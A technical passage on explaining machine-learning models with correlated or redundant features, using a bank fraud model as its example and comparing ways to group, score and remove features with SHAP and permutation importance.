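The maximum file count is almost enough by itself, but removing any single column, including that one, hardly affects the model's performance. Whether the maximum seems decisive or dispensable depends on which result one sees, because the other columns carry most of the same information. A third of the simulated tables have only one partition, so their average, maximum and minimum are the same number.

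The differences look smaller in $R^2$ than in error. Dropping one column raises the unexplained variance from 0.2% to as much as 1.2%, which is six times as high. Cutura and Prakash also compared the two-column and 17-column models over 50 random splits of the data and found that the other 15 columns added 0.023 to $R^2$ on average, which Cutura and Prakash consider a small but real gain.

XGBoost, the boosting software used to train the model, can score each column's importance by the improvement from the tree splits that use it. By this measure, the maximum accounted for about 80% of the total importance and the average about 16%. But the average alone has a rank correlation of 0.965 with the outcome, so its 16% understates how much it could predict without the maximum.

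Cutura and Prakash argue that file counts dominate because of how compaction works, not as an artefact of the model. The evidence is strongest for the simpler question of whether a table needs compaction at all. With their settings, it does exactly when some partition has more than four files. The maximum and average file counts per partition are similar in most tables, but they are not interchangeable for this decision. For example, a table with nine partitions of one file each and a tenth of ten files needs compaction. Its maximum of 10 is above the cut-off of four, but its average of 1.9 is below it.

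All these results come from retrained models, so they don't show how the original 17-column model used its columns. The experiment also never dropped the maximum and the average together, which would have tested directly how much the model depends on file counts per partition.

### Other tables with overlapping columns

A column that is highly correlated with another isn't always dispensable. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) started with the 25 columns that ranked highest by SHAP and dropped the lower-ranked member of highly correlated pairs until 20 columns remained. It kept all of the top ten, because removing one often made the model worse. It also warns that SHAP sometimes gives one member of a correlated pair a positive value and the other a negative one. In the fraud model this would happen if two copies of spending level had weights of 3.0 and −1.0.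 Together they would still add 2.0 to customer A's score, but an analyst who saw only the second copy would think that high spending counted in the customer's favour.

*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks on water systems, includes a case close to the m-copies example. The dataset had five altered copies of each of several sensor columns, made by multiplying the raw value by a random factor or adding random noise. When the researchers summed the mean absolute attributions of each sensor and its copies, temperature had 50.1% of the total and dissolved solids had 33.0%. They then repeated the analysis without the simulated rows. Eight of the nine most important columns still belonged to those two sensors, but the order within each group changed, and a scaled copy of temperature ranked first while the raw temperature ranked third. The ranking of sensors was therefore much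 more dependable than the ranking of columns. The model was of little practical use, because the sensor columns had defined the labels it was supposed to predict.

Adding up attributions does not always restore the original value. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) tested this on synthetic data with labels from a known formula. The researchers trained a neural network on the informative columns, then added two redundant and two irrelevant columns and trained it again. The labels and informative columns were unchanged, but the summed SHAP values from the second network did not match the values from the first. The sums match in the linear m-copies example, but a retrained network may combine the columns differently.

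Different importance measures can also pick different members of the same group. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, deliberately kept many overlapping statistics of the models' uncertainty. Several measures broadly agreed on the top features but favoured different statistics. For example, logistic regression highlighted the uncertainty of answers, while a mutual information measure favoured total uncertainty. The researchers treat this as an advantage because each measure gives another view of the data. In any single ranking, however, the top statistic may be standing in for several others.

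Replacing two overlapping columns with their average before training prevents the split, but it can make the average appear less important than an independent column of the same weight. The average of two standardised columns with correlation $c$ has a variance of $(1+c)/2$, so with a weight of 1 its permutation importance is $1 + c$, compared with 2 for the independent column. The difference is small for near-copies and grows as the correlation falls. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where the model received only the average.

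### Whether readers notice redundant columns

An analyst who knew that eight entries were near-copies could mentally merge them, but the evidence suggests that many would not notice. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant received census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, and one of two explanation tools. Five used SHAP and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so users can see how it works directly.

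The researchers had planted several problems in the data, including two columns, "Education" and "EducationNum", that contained the same information. They asked participants how each column related to income, and counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further as noticing the problem. Even by this generous standard, only three of the 11 participants noticed. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The sample is small, and there was no comparison group without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the tools helped or hindered.

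Training a program to do the task can show whether the explanations contain the information needed for it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, used the same census data to create many datasets, about half of them with a redundant pair of columns. In the others, they randomised one of the two columns so that the two no longer matched. They trained a model on each dataset, then gave a neural network 1,000 rows at a time, with the model's predictions and an explanation of each. The network's task was to detect whether the dataset contained the redundant pair. The researchers also varied the share of rows in which the two columns matched.

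| What the network received | 10% of rows match | 50% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 74.7% | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| GAM | 56.5% | 84.0% | 71.9% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% |
| Predictions without explanations | 57.6% | 53.7% | 58.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%. SHAP values clearly show signs of redundancy, while LIME was no better than no explanation. The GAM results at 50% and 90% varied too much between runs to be very informative, with standard errors of about 25 percentage points.

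The SHAP result is an upper limit on what a person might manage. The network was trained on labelled examples and received 1,000 explanations at once, whereas an analyst at OCBC reads one customer's list of ten. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the redundant-column task, but they did test them on another planted problem, in which missing ages were filled in with the average. Given SHAP values for 1,000 rows, the network was right every time and people were right 67% of the time. Given SHAP values for a single row, the network was right only 63% of the time.

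More experience may not help much. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 23 data scientists ten questions about a model and its SHAP charts. Novices answered 81% correctly and experts 74%, a small difference given how much individuals varied. The experts tended to skim the charts, while the novices studied them closely. The questions did not cover redundant columns, but skimming is unlikely to reveal that two entries with different names describe the same thing. A table of correlations between the columns would show this without any explanation method.

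## Scoring and removing features in groups

After using a correlation table to find which columns overlap, an analyst can treat each overlapping set as one feature group. Ten copies of spending level then get one score, and the test replaces them all at once. The analyst forms the groups, scores them, and removes them in ranked order, and the choices made at each step can change the result.

### Forming the groups

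The simplest rule is to group features by the raw series they come from. The program that computes a bank's aggregate features already records the source of each one, so the bank can put all summaries of incoming payments in one group and all summaries of outgoing payments in another. This rule needs no threshold, and the bank can fix the groups before anyone sees an explanation.

*Predicting overall survival in synchronous metastatic nasopharyngeal carcinoma using a stacking ensemble* (Che, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups features by clinical meaning, using data from 413 patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis. Two of the features, the number of affected organs and the number of tumours outside the original site, had a rank correlation of 0.879. Measures of how far the cancer had spread remained among the most influential predictors when scored as a group, so their importance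 did not depend on how the model split credit between the two counts.

Grouping columns by the series they come from can put together columns that have little in common, such as the number of payments and the mean payment. It can also separate near-copies, such as a money mule's incoming and outgoing totals, which may almost match even though they come from different series.

Clustering uses the correlations themselves. A common version works like this:

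1. Put each column in its own group.
2. Find the two groups whose members have the highest average correlation with each other, and join them.
3. Repeat until no two groups have an average correlation at or above a chosen threshold.

Suppose four summaries of a customer's payments have these correlations:

| | Median | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Median | | 0.75 | 0.55 |
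| Sum | | | 0.65 |

The mean and median join first, at 0.95. The sum joins them at 0.775, the average of 0.80 and 0.75, and the maximum joins last, at 0.63. The threshold determines where this process stops:

| Threshold | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Mean and median; sum; maximum |
| 0.7 | Mean, median and sum; maximum |
| 0.6 | All four together |

The groups also depend on the rule for joining them. A stricter rule uses the lowest correlation between features in two groups instead of the average. With a threshold of 0.6, this rule keeps the maximum separate because its correlation with the median is only 0.55.

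Fichtelmann and Westermayr (2026), in *Machine learning for smell*, chose the threshold by comparing silhouette scores across a range of values. Their models predicted the odour strength of molecules from 217 chemical descriptors, many of them highly correlated. A silhouette score measures how much closer each item is to its own group than to the nearest other group, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The best threshold, 0.75, gave 131 groups but a silhouette score of only 0.33. With 217 descriptors in 131 groups, at least 45 groups must contain a single descriptor.

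*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) groups columns by their attributions, because correlations between columns describe the data and not how the model uses it. The method links two columns if they tend to have large attributions for the same rows, then searches the resulting network for tightly linked clusters, called modules. If the model ignores a column that is nearly a copy of another, the method cannot group the two, because the ignored column's attribution is always zero. The module would describe the current model correctly but would not show that the ignored column could replace one of its members after retraining.

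### Three ways to score a group

The easiest way to score a group for one customer is to add its members' attributions. For customer A, ten copies of spending level at 0.2 each add up to 2.0, so spending ranks first again. Adding attributions doesn't require retraining the model or change its predictions.

For a global score, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, add the contributions within each row before taking the absolute value:

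$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j \in G}\varphi_{ij}\Bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows and $\varphi_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ in row $i$. The group's score is never larger than the sum of its members' separate importance scores, and it equals that sum when the members' contributions all have the same sign within each row.

Fichtelmann and Westermayr instead took the absolute SHAP values before adding them. Every column with a nonzero attribution then raises its group's score, so a large group of weak, noisy columns can outrank a small, useful group. When the contributions are added before taking the absolute value, unrelated noise partly cancels.

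A second way is to treat the group as one player in the Shapley calculation, so that all its columns enter together or stay at the baseline together. This also reduces the number of subsets, since 18 groups have 262,144 and 280 columns have more than $10^{84}$. The reduction is not always enough. Fichtelmann and Westermayr found SHAP methods that account for correlation infeasible even with 131 groups.

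The third way is to remove the whole group and record the change in the score. These three methods can disagree if the group interacts with other features. For example, the earlier model adds an extra 1.0 when spending and night-time share are both high. Suppose it now uses the average of two copies of spending level. The customer's score is 3.8.

| Method | Spending group | Night-time share | Total |
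|---|---|---|---|
| Add the members' attributions | 2.67 | 1.13 | 3.8 |
| Treat the group as one player | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Remove the group whole | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

Adding up the attributions within the spending group gives it two thirds of the extra 1.0, as before. Treating the group as one player gives it half, the same as with a single spending column. Removing either group eliminates the extra 1.0, so removal counts it in full for each.

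All three methods give the group the same score if they use the same baseline and the group does not interact with anything outside it. Interactions inside the group don't affect this agreement. For the maximum of sum and median, every method gives the group a score of 1, although removing either column alone changes nothing.

Permutation importance has to be measured for the group as a whole, because the features' separate scores do not sum to the group's score. Ten copies of spending level have a permutation importance of 0.08 each, or 0.8 in total, but shuffling them together gives 8.0, the value for the original column. The shuffle has to move each customer's ten values to another customer as a block, because the copies would no longer match if each column were shuffled separately.

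Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, give a formula that explains the gap. They measure importance by the variance of a feature's SHAP values, and for two features

$$\text{var}(\varphi_1 + \varphi_2) = \text{var}(\varphi_1) + \text{var}(\varphi_2) + 2\,\text{cov}(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)$$

With two copies of spending level, this variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and half of the group's importance comes from the covariance. In an additive model, permutation importance is twice this variance, or 8.0. Nohara and colleagues write that a group's importance is larger than the sum of its members' importances, but that is true only if the covariance is positive.

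### When signs cancel

Suppose a model gives this month's spending a weight of 1.0 and last month's a weight of −1.0, so it responds to changes in spending. The two features have a correlation of 0.95. Each has a mean absolute attribution of 0.80, but the group has a mean absolute attribution of only 0.25, because the two contributions nearly cancel for most customers.

Bosschieter and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a million rows. A group of two identical columns was twice as important as either column. A group of two independent columns with opposite effects was slightly more important than either column, but when the opposing columns were also highly correlated, the group was less important than either.

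The low group score is accurate because removing both months together would hardly change most customers' scores, even though removing only one would change them a lot. An analyst can detect the problem by dividing the group's score by the sum of its members' scores. The ratio is 1 for exact copies with equal weights and about 0.16 for the two months of spending.

Some methods cancel signs even when the columns carry the same information. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, score a column by how consistently it moves in the same direction as the model's output:

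$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{N}{D}\right)$$

$D$ is the total amount of joint movement, and $N$ is the part in the same direction minus the part in opposite directions. For a group, both are sums over its members. If a group contains spending level and a copy with its sign reversed, $N$ is 0 and the group scores 0.5, the same as a column unrelated to the output. The analyst would have to align the signs before grouping.

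### Removing groups from the fraud model

With ten copies of spending level, customer A's removal count is 4. Removing the whole spending group lowers the score from 3.4 to 1.4 in one step, which brings the count back to 1. The table compares the two ways of counting for the first three customers.

| Customer | Removal count by column | Removal count by group | Columns replaced when removing groups |
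|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 11 |

Customer C again needs two removals, one for each separate reason for the flag. However, the grouped test replaces more columns than the ungrouped one, so it can change much of the row even when it removes few groups.

A low count does not show that the groups are valid either. Customer D has 60 small features worth 0.05 each. If they come from six series with ten columns each, removing five of those groups ends the flag, whereas removing columns one at a time takes 33. But six arbitrary groups of ten would give the same count, and one group of all 65 columns would give a count of 1. Analysts have to justify a grouping by the data's origin or correlations before they run the removal test.

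In customer A's case, the spending group is 10 of the 12 columns, and removing any ten columns ends the flag, so a control that removes ten random columns cannot show whether the spending group is special. The control would be more informative in a table of 280 columns, but it would still favour the group, because ten random columns come from many groups and leave their near-copies in place. Removing other whole groups of similar size is a fairer comparison.

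Replacing all the features in a group together avoids many impossible rows. For example, if one donor customer supplies the values for all the payment columns, the largest payment cannot exceed the total. Column means are less reliable, because the mean variance generally does not equal the square of the mean standard deviation. Even with a donor, the new values may conflict with columns outside the group.

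Two groups can also replace each other, as incoming and outgoing payments might for a money mule. Moradi gives a measure for this case, where $\Delta$ is the drop in output after removing a module:

$$\text{Syn}(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

Moradi reads a positive value as synergy between modules, but in a removal test it can also mean that the modules are substitutes. For example, if the score is the maximum of two groups' values, both equal to 1, removing either group does nothing and removing both lowers the score by 1, so the measure is +1. If the score is the minimum, both groups are necessary, and the measure is −1. Moradi found a positive value for education and income and suggested that the two interact, but substitution would also give a positive value.

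### Groups in published studies

Bosschieter and colleagues used data from 1,396 visits by 521 young people to detect a symptom of depression. They divided 154 columns into nine groups, such as sleep, personality and brain scans. The most important group was life events and trauma, although only five of its columns were among the top 20. Twelve of the group's columns were highly correlated and each got a fairly low score. They described life events by whether they were chronic, whether they were controllable and how they turned out.

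Five of the nine groups scored higher than the best single column. That comparison favours the groups because they contain many columns, so agreement with other group methods is better evidence. Summed contributions and two permutation methods all ranked life events and personality as the top two groups. Tests of memory and reasoning ranked third by summed contributions but fifth and seventh by permutation.

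A model trained on only the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine. The other six groups still had clear importance in the full model, so they must have shared much of their information with the top three. Grouping the features had dealt with redundancy within each group, but redundancy between groups remained.

The second dataset covered 105,336 hip replacements. A group of columns about each patient's community, such as income and education levels, was about eight times as important as race for predicting death within 90 days, and more important than age and sex combined. Some of this difference could be noise, because only about 300 patients (0.3%) died, the method computes importance on the training data, and a group with many columns has more chances to fit random patterns.

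In Nohara and colleagues' hospital data, the model had 1,714 columns for 1,534 stroke patients. Ten of the columns held scores for how well the patient managed daily activities on admission. Grouped together, these ten became the second most important feature, about level with the total score for stroke severity.

Grouping improved compactness less in the odour study. The leading groups described polarity, molecular weight and molecular shape, which fits what chemists know about how molecules reach the nose. But the lower-ranked groups had a larger combined effect than the leading ones, so a short list would still have left out much of what influenced the predictions.

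Moradi tested how much information the sums retain. A model given 128 separate attributions had an AUROC of 0.912, and one given 18 module sums had 0.909 with a fifth as many parameters. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Computing the 18 sums still requires the original model and all its inputs, so this result does not show that the bank could drop 110 columns.

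In another of Moradi's tables, summed attributions and removal rank modules differently. Removing the module with the largest average attribution, 1.247, lowered $R^2$ by 0.018, less than the 0.026 drop from removing a module with an average of only 0.109. Attributions with opposite signs cancelling out, or interactions between modules, could explain the difference.

Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, present a revised score called ExCIR. For a group, it finds the weighted average of the columns that correlates most strongly with the output, then scores that average. In simulated data from 20 car sensors, the top ten sensors were almost tied, with scores between 0.111 and 0.127. The groups were much further apart:

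| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.428 |
| Environment | 0.226 |
| Dynamics | 0.207 |
| Powertrain | 0.177 |
| Tires | 0.143 |
| Speed | 0.114 |

These scores may not be comparable, so their apparently strong support for grouping is uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the brake sensor alone a score of 0.392 instead of 0.127, and the higher score is close to that of the whole control group. The published formula is also hard to interpret because its numerator depends only on the difference between the column's mean and the output's mean, so a column identical to the output would score 0.

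### Changing the model instead

Grouping features does not change the model. The main alternatives are to drop redundant features, to rank the remaining features again after each removal, and to average explanations over many models.

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested column dropping on loan data by comparing the top 20 columns by SHAP with the pruned set of 20 described earlier. With the pruned set, AUROC rose from 0.6641 to 0.6658 for a boosted-tree model and from 0.6720 to 0.6725 for an additive one. The paper reports no margin of error, and gains this small could be chance. More usefully, about ten columns predicted nearly as well as all 87, so the bank could have far fewer columns to explain.

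Recursive feature elimination drops columns one at a time:

1. Train the model.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining column.
3. Drop the least important one.
4. Repeat until no columns remain, then choose the set with the lowest error.

The version that needs less computation ranks the columns only once, at the start. In Gregorutti and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, recomputing the ranking cut the error from 0.23 to 0.042 when two columns were left but made little difference when more remained. An older comparison on a real dataset favoured the fixed ranking, but it did not examine correlation.

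The fraud model with ten copies of spending level shows why recomputing helps and where it falls short. Assume that training always divides the weight equally among the remaining copies and that the three original features are independent. With only two columns left, the methods give these results:

| Method | Columns kept | Share of the score's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking fixed at the start | Night-time share and newness | 20% |
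| Ranking recomputed each time | Two copies of spending level | 80% |
| One column from each of the top two groups | Spending level and night-time share | 93% |

The fixed ranking drops every copy of spending level, because each starts with an importance of only 0.08. If importance is recomputed, each remaining copy's importance rises as the others are removed. With three copies left, each has an importance of 0.89, above newness at 0.72. With two left, each has 2.0, above night-time share at 1.28, so the procedure drops night-time share and keeps two identical columns. Grouping the copies first avoids both losing spending level entirely and keeping a duplicate of it.

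Recomputing attributions during a removal test is different because the test does not retrain the model. In the linear fraud model, each copy keeps its attribution of 0.2 no matter how many other copies are removed, so customer A's removal count stays at 4.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values across models, using a procedure called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It trains 200 boosted-tree models with random settings and limits each tree to 10% to 50% of the columns, so that different models rely on different near-copies. It discards models that predict much worse than the best one, then selects up to 30 that differ most in the columns they use. It averages the SHAP values of the selected models and reports how much the values vary between them.

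DASH produced the repeatable breast cancer rankings described earlier, with an agreement of 0.925 between runs. Retraining with different random seeds and averaging the results reached about 0.86, and matched DASH in simulations with a correlation of 0.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from averaging independent models.

Averaging does not shorten an explanation, though. One stated aim of the method is to give similar importance to correlated features that contribute equally. If each model used one randomly chosen copy of spending level, averaging would give each of the ten copies an importance of 0.2. For a model that averages these models' outputs, customer A's removal count would again be 4.

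The count can be worse for the live model. Suppose it uses only one of the ten copies. Its own attributions rank that copy first, so the count is 1. The averaged ranking puts night-time share and newness first, followed by the ten copies in a tie, so ending the flag would take 7.5 removals on average. Adding up the averaged attributions within the spending group would bring the count back to 1.

### Objections to grouping

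A group score can hide differences between its members, such as an informative gap between a customer's mean and median payment. Listing the members' signed attributions below the group score keeps those differences visible. The analyst can also remove one member at a time while leaving the others in place.

Thresholds are partly arbitrary, as the four payment columns showed. Moradi recommends repeating the clustering on resampled data and choosing settings that consistently give similar groups. This guards against groups that appear by chance, but several thresholds can each give stable groups at different levels of detail. The exact threshold matters little if a conclusion holds at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, but any dependence on the threshold should be reported.

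Dropping columns and retraining avoids group scores but produces a different model, so an explanation of it cannot account for the original model's decisions. Suppose two spending columns with a correlation of 0.95 each have a weight of 1.0. A customer has 0.4 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and the remaining features add 0.5. The score is 1.8, which is above the threshold, so the bank flags the customer. If the bank drops the second column and retrains, the first gets a weight of 1.95 and the score falls to 1.28, which is below the threshold.

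Nohara and colleagues make a similar case for grouping features rather than rebuilding the model, because rebuilding takes time and may reduce accuracy. Retraining still makes sense for a bank that wants a simpler model, as long as the bank explains future decisions with the new model and past decisions with the old one.

### What to report with a removal count

Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues note that deletion results depend on the replacement value, the number of steps and how many top features the test covers. In their comparison with SHAP, they found a statistically significant difference in deletion scores under one protocol but none under another. A removal count is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce without these details.

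The table shows a full report on customer A for the model with ten copies of spending level. The random averages cover all possible orders of the 12 columns or the three groups.

| Item | Result for customer A |
|---|---|
| Model and decision | Original model, no retraining; score 3.4, threshold 1.65 |
| Ranking | Signed attributions relative to the average customer; order fixed |
| Replacement value | Column mean |
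| Correlation structure | Ten spending columns with a correlation of 1; the other two columns independent |
| Groups | Formed by shared origin: spending (10 columns), night-time share (1), newness (1) |
| Removal count by column | 4 of 12; random order averages 6.5 |
| Removal count by group | 1 of 3, replacing ten columns; random order averages 2 |
| Score when the flag ends | 1.6 by column; 1.4 by group |
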